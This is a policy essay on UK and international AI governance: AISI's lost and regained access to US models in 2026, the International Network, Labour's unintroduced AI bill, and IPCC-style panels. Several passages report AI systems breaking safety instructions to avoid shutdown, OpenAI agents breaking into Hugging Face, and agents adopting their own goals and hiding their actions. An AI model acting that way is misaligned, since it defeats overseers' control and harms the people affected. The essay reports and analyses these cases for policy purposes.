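Some MPs have judged AISI as if it were a regulator. In a Commons debate in May 2026, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that AISI's analysis of models before release had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than three million sexualised images. This criticism is a little unfair, because AISI concentrates on other dangers, such as cyber attacks and biological weapons. But ministers invite MPs to judge it as a regulator when they cite it in reply to questions about regulation. In April 2026, Narayan described its role more modestly, saying that it builds evidence to inform the government's decisions.

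### The access dispute of 2026

AISI's dependence on other people's consent became a practical problem in September 2026, though the signs had appeared earlier in the year.

According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, under an American executive order in June the US government would get a "voluntary" and exclusive preview of the most powerful models before any other "trusted partner" received them. Ten days after publishing the order, the US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had seen both models before their release. Another speaker in the same debate said that Anthropic had been given less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who was not a US citizen. The restrictions were temporary, but they showed how quickly the US government could cut off foreign access.

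On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a small group of approved organisations that did not include AISI. This was the first time the institute had missed the tests before an Anthropic release, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which drew on Financial Times reporting. In response, the Cabinet Office pointed out that AISI had tested Astra only the week before.

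Early reports treated the decision as Anthropic's own. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the company had declined to submit the model. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the Financial Times story, reported that some British officials suspected, without confirmation, that Washington had asked the company not to submit it. The British government had been worried before the launch, and the same account says that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to the newest models would mean.

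The suspicion was well founded. Later in September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them, a story summarised in Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (25 September 2026). Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

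The evidence that the request was made is strong. Politico had two sources, one of them the senior official, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The link with Mythos 5.1 is less certain. Anthropic said that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. This is consistent with Anthropic following the request, but it does not prove that the request was the reason for restricting access.

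AISI's early access to Astra can be consistent with the official's claim that the policy covered every new model, because the White House had asked to be the first tester, not the only one. AISI can still see a model before the public does if American testers finish quickly, but it may receive the model too late to influence the release if they take their time.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1. He said that its relationships with companies still let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". AISI could therefore follow the general progress of AI without seeing every model, which is reasonable for a research programme. But an inspectorate would fail at its main task if it missed some of the most capable models.

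Parliament also had trouble getting access to AISI. On 7 September the chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee complained to de Zoete that AISI had left a July meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when MPs would be away. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) asked for an urgent alternative.

Washington soon reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan announced the change in London the next day. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that he had lobbied for it himself and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. He said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation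 of models. But when Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Britain thus regained early access to American models without any right to it. AISI can test a model early only if the company offers it and the US government does not object.

### The International Network

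AISI has always done some of its work with partners. In April 2024 it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and to share research, access and staff. The two institutes later evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. AISI also made agreements with French and Canadian partners that year.

The International Network brought such partnerships into one group. Governments agreed on the idea at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the members first met in San Francisco that November. The founders, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU takes part through the European AI Office, which, unlike AISI, can legally require developers to provide information.

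The network has no treaty and no authority over companies. Its most practical work is joint testing, in which several institutes run the same tests and compare their methods and results. An exercise on AI agents, published in July 2025, covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. Its purpose was more to improve the tests than to rank the models. Governments would need such shared methods before they could apply a capability threshold.

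In December 2025 the members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the group's title and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The new name describes the work more accurately, and it probably also suits governments that no longer want to talk about safety, especially the American one. As coordinator, Britain can help set the agenda and bring members together, but it cannot tell another institute what to test.

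The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice in evaluation. AISI has also kept signing bilateral agreements, including one with its Australian counterpart in May 2026. In June it issued a joint statement with Germany, whose interest had evidently grown since 2023.

### A network or an agency?

Supporters of a network can point to its speed. AISI was testing unreleased models about three months after its launch, whereas the IAEA took decades to acquire its present powers. Institutes can also revise a test without a ratification vote whenever it becomes too easy for new models.

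AISI's expertise is another advantage. Governments cannot write sensible rules about dangerous capabilities until somebody can measure them, and AISI has shown that a public body can recruit people with the skills to do so. Trust is also an advantage, because companies and security agencies will share a dangerous model more readily with a close ally than with an organisation whose members include their rivals.

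AISI's tests are voluntary, so the system works only while companies want to take part. Companies benefit because AISI finds faults that they can repair before criminals exploit them, which helps to explain why so many developers have cooperated. But the incentive is weakest when a test might delay a valuable product or anger the developer's own government. The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* reported concern after the Mythos 5.1 decision that Britain's cooperative approach might not be enough. Gina Neff, who directs a centre for technology and democracy at Cambridge, thought that it would be difficult to defend voluntary testing to the British public if leading companies stopped cooperating. Mitk.am published her comments in Armenian, together with those of the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who called AISI Britain's main strength and warned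 that a weaker institute would weaken Britain's claim to lead on AI safety.

A network also depends on the governments that host its members. The American institute is the network's most important member because most leading developers are American, but it has a small budget and has changed its name twice since its launch. The White House's request in September concerned models that only American companies could supply, and no other member of the network could have offered a substitute.

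An agency would probably not have done better if the United States had stayed outside it. Even the IAEA inspects the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty only at civilian sites they have offered. Powerful countries rarely accept the same checks as everyone else, and an AI treaty would be unlikely to change that.

A treaty could make it harder for a government to back out quietly. In September 2026 Washington broke no agreement guaranteeing AISI access, and the public learned of its request only because people spoke to a journalist. Institutes like AISI could still supply the tests and much of the staff for an agency, so governments do not have to choose between the institutes and an agency. But the network cannot make a government keep allowing access, and its members have not promised to meet when one of their tests shows that a model has become dangerous.

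## What changed under Keir Starmer?

The Labour Party came to power in July 2024 with a manifesto, quoted by Computer Weekly, that pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Rishi Sunak had declined to make that promise. Binding regulation could have made AISI's voluntary tests mandatory for developers, and it would have given Britain rules of its own to recommend to other governments. Starmer's government had not introduced a bill by the time he left office two years later.

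### The bill that never appeared

Peter Kyle, who later became technology secretary, had described the plan in February 2024, while Labour was in opposition. He wanted a statutory code that would require AI companies to share information about their testing, according to *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, a briefing by the law firm Bird & Bird. The EU's AI Act covers far more than such a code would.

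The new government was more cautious in July 2024 in its first King's Speech, the list of planned laws that the monarch reads out at the start of a parliamentary session. It said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, but it did not commit to introducing a law or explain what one would require.

Observers expected a draft by the end of 2024. None appeared, and by March 2026 there had been no consultation either, according to *The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion article in Computer Weekly. Ministers' language weakened over the same period. In July 2025 a minister writing to a member of the House of Lords still described a clear "ambition to bring forward AI legislation" (Twycross, 2025). On 26 January 2026 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior technology minister, promised only to keep peers informed if the government decided to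 consult on "any potential legislation" (Lords transcript, Parallel Parliament). A week later Lord Leong told the Lords that the government would "legislate where necessary" (Hansard, *AI Superintelligence*, 2026).

The King's Speech of May 2026 did not mention an AI bill, although the government had repeatedly committed to one, as IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* pointed out. Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* found that AI was only a minor part of other bills. One of these would let businesses test new products, including AI, under controlled conditions where existing rules slowed them down. That might help companies that use AI, but it would place no duties on the developers Labour had promised to regulate.

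One of ministers' two defences of the delay was that existing regulators should oversee the vast majority of AI systems "at point of use", as Lord Vallance of Balham wrote in July 2025. Lloyd often repeated this argument. It works well for a medical device that uses AI, because the medicines regulator can assess the device, but less well for the frontier models the manifesto was about, which might be dangerous before any regulated business has adopted them.

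Twycross gave the other argument, writing that legislation "must fit within a broader global approach to AI security". This made British law depend partly on what other countries did, but she did not say what global approach Britain wanted. Andy Burnham's government has since said it will seek international agreement through the G20 before it introduces dedicated legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

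His ministers have also tried a quicker route. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that in October 2026 they proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give them wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If the clause becomes law, Britain will have the legal power of inspection that AISI lacks, but using it against a company in California would be much harder than enacting it.

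### Refusing the Paris statement

The Starmer government's best-known decision on international AI policy was to decline to sign the Paris statement on 11 February 2025. About 60 countries signed, including France, China, India, Japan and Canada. They pledged to make AI open, inclusive, ethical, safe and sustainable. On governance, they stressed "the need for a global reflection" on subjects ranging from safety to linguistic diversity and intellectual property, according to Computer Weekly.

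The government said it agreed with much of the statement. But a spokesperson said it offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with harder questions about national security, as reported in BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street also said the statement did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025).

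The complaint about clarity was fair, since a call for reflection does not specify what any government should do. But Britain had accepted vague wording before, in its own Bletchley Declaration. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the Paris text the government disagreed with.

The objection about security is more convincing. Feryal Clark, a junior technology minister, told MPs in March that Britain had worked hard on wording that balanced opportunity with security but had not reached agreement on every part. She did not say what wording Britain had wanted. In July, Twycross repeated the official explanation almost word for word and also did not say what a clearer plan for global governance would contain.

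Many observers suspected that Britain was following the United States, which had also refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance had just warned the summit that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". Downing Street denied any connection, and Starmer's spokesperson claimed not to know the American position, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. This is hard to believe after months of negotiation and Vance's public speech, though the spokesperson may have meant only that Washington had not formally explained its decision.

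A Labour MP said more frankly in The Guardian that Britain had "little strategic room but to be downstream of the US". The MP feared that American companies would stop working with AISI if they thought Britain too restrictive. On this account, Washington did not need to ask for anything, because Britain already knew it could lose that cooperation. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it would help its members work with American partners.

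There is also evidence that Britain was not simply imitating the United States. American officials had reportedly disliked the references to "sustainable and inclusive" AI, yet Britain joined a separate coalition for sustainable AI at the same summit. It also signed agreements on cybersecurity and on AI's effects on work. The Law Gazette wrote that the two governments had refused to sign "apparently for contrary reasons", Britain because it found the text too weak and the United States because it opposed regulation in general.

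The American refusal probably made it easier for Britain to stay out, and may have been the deciding factor, but nobody has produced evidence that Washington asked it to. The fear about AISI was reasonable in any case, because the White House did interrupt the institute's access to new models in 2026, although for reasons unrelated to British regulation.

Britain continued to take part in the AI summits. Clark promised that it would be "an active and eager participant in all future AI Summits", and the next was held in India in February 2026. When Leong described Britain's international work to the Lords on 3 February, he spoke of "championing international safety standards" through bodies such as the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, but did not set out a British aim for the meeting in India. In June, Lloyd listed the summit series first among the forums in which Britain worked with other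 countries. Ministers were willing to attend and cooperate, but in these statements they did not call for the summits to create a permanent body.

### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025, three days after the refusal in Paris, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute.

The main addition to the institute's remit was a team on criminal misuse. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the team would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that he had told the institute to take a leading role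 in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". AISI's later tests of Chinese open-weight models fit that instruction.

Kyle removed bias and freedom of speech from AISI's remit. He said that his department would deal with bias through other programmes, including a competition for ways to make AI fairer. It is uncertain how much work this removed from AISI. According to eWeek, the institute's stated aim in 2023 was to "explore all the risks", including social harms. But its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. If he was right, its staff had spent little time on the subjects Kyle dropped.

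The institute continued to study biological, chemical and cyber threats, and Kyle said that its work "won't change". In Munich he spoke about people who might misuse AI. His letter said that danger could also come "from the models themselves", a concern he took from Yoshua Bengio's international scientific report. The institute was still working on this in January 2026, when Lloyd said that one of its priorities was to track abilities that could help AI evade human control, and that it supported a £15 million research programme on keeping AI systems aligned with human values.

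The new name therefore changed the institute's politics more than its daily work. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute objected to the partnership with defence scientists, which it took as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security. It warned that weaknesses in such systems could themselves threaten national security.

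Kyle's description of who would receive the institute's research mattered more to anyone hoping for an international agency. Sunak had said that Britain would make the institute's work available to the world. In his written statement to Parliament, Kyle said that Britain would share the research "with our allies" and called on the democratic world to maintain its leadership in AI. AISI continued to publish much of its work, but its close work with British defence and security bodies would make it harder for China to trust it as the core of a worldwide inspectorate.

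### What ministers said about an agency

In June 2025 an MP asked whether the technology department had assessed the merits of an international AI safety agency based in the UK. In her written answer of 1 July, Clark described AISI as a "central example of our leadership", praised its staff and mentioned its partnerships with the United States, Canada and others. She did not say whether the department had made an assessment, or whether an agency was a good idea.

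The government had given much the same answer to a broader question earlier that year. After Lord St John of Bletso raised AI governance in a debate on financial talks with China, a minister at HM Treasury wrote to him about AISI's links with similar institutes abroad. The minister's examples included AISI's agreement with the American institute, but none involved China.

On 23 June 2026, near the end of Starmer's time in office, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones asked Lloyd whether Britain should now champion binding international obligations on AI. He also asked when it would ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which it had signed in September 2024. Lloyd replied that the convention was flexible and suited Britain's sector-by-sector approach. She gave no date for ratification and did not address binding obligations.

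Another peer suggested that international rules should sort AI by risk, as with atomic energy. Lloyd thought it best to keep working through existing forums so that countries could be "agile and nimble". A third peer asked whether any agreement would depend on China, which might not be willing, and on an American government that preferred leading the world to regulating alongside other countries. He also asked Lloyd to define British sovereignty in AI, and she answered only that question, by listing investments in British computing and models.

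The junior ministers who gave these replies neither endorsed nor rejected an international agency, and none of them reported Starmer's own view. Lloyd's preference for existing forums came closest to a policy. It suggests she saw little need for a new body, but she may have been avoiding a commitment on a subject her seniors had not considered.

### Pressure for a ban on superintelligence

Many of the parliamentarians who asked for an international agreement wanted it to deal with superintelligence, AI that would far surpass the best human minds. ControlAI, a British campaign group, organised much of the pressure. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians from different parties, including the former defence secretary Lord Browne of Ladyton, had backed its campaign, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

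The statement they supported asked Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems, so the number of supporters does not show how many wanted stronger measures. Some wanted to go much further. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, a Labour parliamentarian argued that Britain should make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, turn AISI into the regulator and lead negotiations for an international prohibition. Jonathan Berry, a former Conservative AI minister who sits in the Lords as Viscount Camrose, called for binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models, an idea close to a capability threshold.

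The Lords debated the subject twice in January 2026. On 8 January a peer urged the government to stop the development of superintelligence on British soil and to push for an international agreement against it, according to Hansard (2026). On 29 January the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked what plans ministers had to propose an international moratorium. He argued that countries had made arms control treaties during the Cold War, and that more than 98 per cent of all countries had ratified the convention banning chemical weapons.

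Hunt also borrowed an argument from Baroness Harding, who had pointed to Mary Warnock's committee on human embryology in the 1980s. The committee proposed that researchers should not keep embryos for more than 14 days, when they could keep them alive for only two days. Britain had settled a moral question before the technology arrived, and its rule helped set a global standard. The example shows that a medium-sized country can influence others by legislating early. But Parliament could control the embryo research because it took place in British laboratories, whereas most frontier AI companies are American.

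Peers from several parties expressed doubts in that debate, according to Hansard. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, called a moratorium "highly desirable" but expected the United States to obstruct one while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, had talked to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute and concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable. He preferred a consultation on regulating general AI that would also consider whether to require companies to give AISI access to their models.

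Lord Markham, for the Conservatives, argued that an AI project would be much easier to hide than a nuclear programme. He feared that a "one-sided moratorium" would let North Korea or a terrorist group develop the technology first. Hunt had asked for an international agreement, so the objection applies only if some countries stay outside it or cheat, though both are serious possibilities. Counting chips might expose a very large secret project, but not if developers learn to build dangerous systems with much less computing power.

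Lloyd spoke last and never mentioned a moratorium. She described AISI's testing, its role in the International Network and Britain's part in shaping the new UN bodies on AI. She said that working closely with the companies was "the best way to proceed", which implied that the government did not want to compel them. She closed by saying that Britain's ambition to lead in developing and deploying AI would "keep us safest of all". It is hard to read her response as anything but a dismissal of Hunt's request, which is how Hersey (2026) took it in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*.

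The campaign continued after Starmer left office. By September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence and to have Britain lead an international coalition against it. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to make much progress without the government's support.

### Retreat, or a different method?

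Critics saw these two years as a retreat. After Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact said that it risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" on safe AI. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* noted that many people saw the refusal as an about-turn, because Labour had earlier planned to regulate AI. Britain had also hosted the first summit, so rejecting the statement of the third was bound to make it look less committed.

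Ministers could answer that they were pursuing the same aim by technical means. AISI continued to test models before their release and began coordinating the International Network. Much of this work depended on American companies, so good relations with Washington were useful for safety as well as trade.

This defence is convincing on testing and research. It also fits the history, because Starmer inherited no plan for a global agency. Sunak had said in July 2023 that the world was a long way from having one, and he had also chosen a national institute over new laws.

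It does not explain the missing bill. Labour had promised binding rules at home, and better tests do not create a duty to take them or to act on the results. The American alliance also did not prevent the government from consulting on a law or telling Parliament whether it wanted an international agency. When Camrose asked in January 2026 whether Britain was making full use of its power to bring countries together on AI safety, Lloyd began her answer with the number of trade deals the government had signed.

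## What was von der Leyen's IPCC-like panel meant to do, and what came of it?

In September 2023, three months after newspapers reported Sunak's interest in a London watchdog, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen suggested a milder option. She wanted a panel of experts, modelled on the IPCC, to tell governments what scientists knew about AI's risks and benefits. The watchdog was never set up, but the International AI Safety Report, which Britain supports, and the UN Scientific Panel now do much of what she wanted from her panel.

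### Three speeches in eight weeks

Von der Leyen put the idea to G20 leaders in Delhi on 10 September. *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20* (von der Leyen, 2023) describes a global framework for AI risks, developed by Europe and its partners, that would include a body similar to the IPCC. Scientists, entrepreneurs and innovators would "provide the knowledge" about AI's possible benefits and harms. The framework would "eventually" have to reach the United Nations' wider membership, but she did not expect the UN to run it from the start.

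Three days later, von der Leyen gave the European Parliament a fuller version in her annual speech on the EU's plans. *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (von der Leyen, 2023) divided the framework into guardrails, governance and guiding innovation. Guardrails meant law, above all the AI Act, which Parliament and the Council were still negotiating. Governance meant a single system of oversight inside Europe and the panel for the rest of the world. To guide innovation, the Commission would open European supercomputers to start-ups and ask companies to follow the Act's principles before it took effect. She hoped these measures would lead to minimum global standards for safe and ethical AI.

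The panel would have "scientists, tech companies and independent experts all around the table". Its work would let governments develop a "fast and globally coordinated response", building on the Hiroshima Process, the G7's talks on AI. Von der Leyen did not say who would appoint the members, who would pay them, or which governments would respond.

Some of the press mistook the panel for a regulator. Bloomberg News' *G-20 Broadens Debate on AI Risks and Mulls Global Oversight* (2023) reported that von der Leyen had suggested an "oversight body" similar to the IPCC, and Research Professional News made the same mistake in its headline, *Commission president Ursula von der Leyen wants IPCC-like body to oversee artificial intelligence*. The IPCC has no oversight powers, and she proposed no powers over companies or states for its AI counterpart. The mistake is understandable because she called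 for regulation in the same speeches, but she left rules to legislators and wanted the panel to supply knowledge.

By the Bletchley summit on 2 November she had a broader plan. Von der Leyen (2023), in *Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety*, mentioned the IPCC only as something she had been thinking about earlier. The debate since then, she said, had shown more clearly what was needed, and she listed four things:

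- an independent scientific community with public money and access to the best supercomputers, so that it could evaluate AI systems itself;
- internationally accepted procedures and standards for testing whether AI is safe;
- reporting and follow-up of every significant incident that errors or misuse cause;
- an international system of alerts, fed by "trusted flaggers", meaning people or organisations whose warnings others have agreed to take seriously.

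Von der Leyen took these ideas from other technologies. She had learned from the history of nuclear physics that scientists must be free to call out dangers. In aviation, people consider it responsible to report an error, investigators publish their findings, and their recommendations are always followed up. She had also learned from cybersecurity that organisations cope better with attacks when they share warnings quickly.

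Seven weeks earlier, von der Leyen had asked for only one of an international agency's six functions, assessing the science. She now wanted three, adding standards and the sharing of incident reports. She still did not ask for an international inspectorate. She wanted binding rules and public authorities with "powers of intervention", but in Europe those powers would belong to a European AI Office, which legislators were then discussing. The Office would enforce the rules for the most advanced models in all 27 member states and cooperate with similar bodies abroad, including the new British and American institutes.

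Sunak had proposed his own IPCC-like panel on 26 October. There is no sign that he took the idea from von der Leyen, and the comparison with the IPCC was common that year. But the British government was now asking for such a panel just as she was turning to other matters.

### How the IPCC works

The IPCC's members are governments, which agree on what each report will cover. They also nominate scientists and elect a bureau, which chooses the authors from those nominees. The authors assess published research and do no new research for the report. They revise their drafts after comments from outside experts and governments. Finally, government delegates must agree on every sentence of the summary for policymakers, with the authors present to make sure the wording still fits the evidence.

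*The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, describes this as a balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility. Its author, Tony Oweke, had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. Governments pay more attention to a report if they helped define its questions, but the findings lose their value if governments can also decide the answers. The IPCC keeps the two apart with elaborate procedures, which is one reason an assessment cycle takes six to seven years. Oweke adds that approving the reports has become harder as climate change has become more political.

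Von der Leyen wanted her panel to include companies, which have no seat of their own on the IPCC. She also wanted a fast response, which a panel with the IPCC's six-year cycle could not support.

She never reconciled the first of these changes with what she said at Bletchley, where she called the independence of scientists "essential". A company that helps write an assessment of AI is assessing its own products. She presumably wanted companies involved because they know things about their products that nobody else does.

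### Can the model work for AI?

The most obvious objection is that evidence about AI goes out of date within months. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cited a study which found that the length of software tasks leading systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double at least ten times during one IPCC cycle. The Panel also described an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence before they make important decisions but may be too late by the time they have it.

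Both AI assessments publish more often than the IPCC to keep pace with AI. Oweke points out, however, that the IPCC's long cycles leave time for extensive review, while the short briefs the UN Panel issues between its annual reports receive less scientific scrutiny. The tradeoff seems worthwhile for a subject that changes this quickly, provided readers know whether they are reading a brief or an annual report.

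The objection that companies hold much of the evidence is harder to answer. Industry also pays for much AI research, and Oweke argues that this steers the field towards commercial uses and away from AI's effects on society.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel's claims about what AI can do relied heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or people close to them. The Panel had itself warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but it did not explain how it had corrected for its reliance on these sources.

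Including companies, as von der Leyen proposed, might give the panel more data but would worsen the conflict of interest. It would probably be better for the panel to rely on public institutes such as AISI, which have no product to sell, even though AISI's access is limited.

Consensus can also weaken a warning. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner who co-chairs the UN Panel, told the General Assembly on 19 June 2026 that "consensus has a cost", according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). She said that forty scientists who must agree end up converging on a middle position, so governments should read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

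One possible remedy is to keep governents out of the drafting, so that the only compromises are between scientists. The other is to publish the experts' disagreements. Tucker and colleagues argued for this because part of the Panel's task is to record where experts differ, but its first report presented a "broad consensus" instead. They wanted competing views set out side by side, with a statement of how strong the evidence is for each.

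Consensus is also useful. The UN Panel has members from the United States, China, Russia and Iran, so a government will find it difficult to dismiss a finding they all accept as propaganda from one country. Consensus may also be easier to reach than Ho and colleagues feared, since Ressa told the Assembly that differences between nations had not been the hardest part. Her account only partly answers their concern, because the members do not speak for their governments and nobody asked the governments to approve the text.

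### The International AI Safety Report

The first of the two successors is the report that governments agreed at Bletchley to support (UK government, 2023). It is simpler than the panel Sunak had proposed a week earlier. Yoshua Bengio chairs it and leads a team of writers. About 30 governments, the EU and the UN have nominated advisers, who comment on drafts. AISI provides the secretariat.

Governments can object to a sentence, but the writers decide the final text, which saves a great deal of time. An interim version appeared in May 2024, little more than six months after Bletchley. Full reports followed in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates between them.

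A yearly report can track changes that a six-year cycle would miss. Asked at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026 what had changed since the previous report, Bengio named the rapid rise of AI agents that work for long periods, hold passwords and have internet access, which makes them harder for people to oversee (Digital Watch, *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of*, 2026). That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

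The report is narrower than von der Leyen's 2023 proposal. It covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage those risks, whereas she also wanted an account of the benefits. It draws on published research and on what developers choose to disclose. It has no treaty or UN resolution behind it, so it depends on continued British support.

### The UN Scientific Panel

In September 2024 an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General recommended a group of scientific experts modelled on the IPCC, according to SpaceDaily. After long negotiations among member states, the UN General Assembly created the panel without a vote on 26 August 2025, through its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

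The Panel's job is to synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It must produce a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report every year, and it may add briefs on particular subjects. It must leave out military AI because governments were unwilling to discuss the subject there. This is a serious gap in an assessment of global risk, but it does not result from the IPCC model.

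Anyone could apply to join the panel. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, Inquirer Plus reported, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Ten come from EU countries and one, Sonia Livingstone, from Britain. Ukraine worried about a conflict of interest involving the expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States objected to how the UN had chosen the members.

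Companies have no seats on the Panel, but Oweke counted four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. One of the 40 members, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind. All members serve as individuals and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. Candidates had to disclose their conflicts of interest, but Tucker and colleagues found that the Panel had published no individual declarations.

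The UN supports the Panel from its existing budget, and donors supply the rest. In July the Panel thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation. Germany and Spain, both EU members, have thus helped pay for a body much like the one von der Leyen proposed, but the Panel did not name the Commission or Britain as donors. Tucker and colleagues complained that the Panel did not disclose how much each donor gave or on what conditions. They did not claim that any donor had influenced the report, but suggested pooling the money so that no government's gift could be matched to a particular piece of work.

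The resolution gives the Panel no right to information from companies. When Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Panel's first brief, he could only encourage experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to engage with it, as dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported.

The Panel completed its preliminary report about three months after its first meeting. Its members split into seven working groups, met online more than 60 times and spent three days together in Madrid. They found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. They also found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous AI. Governments, companies and others already use over 40 types of governance instrument, but rarely measure whether these work. The Panel said it could not yet draw confident conclusions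 on several questions, including how AI will affect jobs and how much it raises the risk of a deliberately created pandemic.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief on 21 September, about ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack it examined, which shows how quickly such a body can work. The Panel's July report had cited laboratory experiments in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, but the brief covered a real case. According to the Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), three conditions for losing control of AI had come together: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

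The Panel did not predict a more serious loss of control, but it did not take that uncertainty as reassurance. It thought the immediate lesson was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity. Its deeper concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do.

This warning was sharper than consensus documents usually contain, and the Panel released it in an unedited version while world leaders were in New York. Some members would have chosen a different emphasis. At an event that day, Barral said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", and Bengio asked people to separate what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate (The Straits Times, *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*).

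In July, Tucker and colleagues thought it unclear whether governments would be able to filter the Panel's findings. The resolution provides for no such step, and the Panel has since stated that the UN neither reviews nor approves its findings. The members' own priorities may matter more than government filtering. Tucker and colleagues noticed that the July report gave more space to catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems, which matched the research interests of some of the best-known members. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel, which cites that report for several of its main points, including the evidence dilemma. The two assessments are therefore less independent than governments reading both might suppose.

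| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Climate science, impacts and possible responses | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Choice of experts | Governments nominate, an elected bureau selects | Chair leads the writers, governments nominate advisers | Secretary-General recommends, General Assembly appoints |
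| Funding | Mostly voluntary contributions from governments | British support | Existing UN budget and voluntary donations |
| Right to company data | None | None | None |
| Government approval of the text | Line by line for the summary | None | None |
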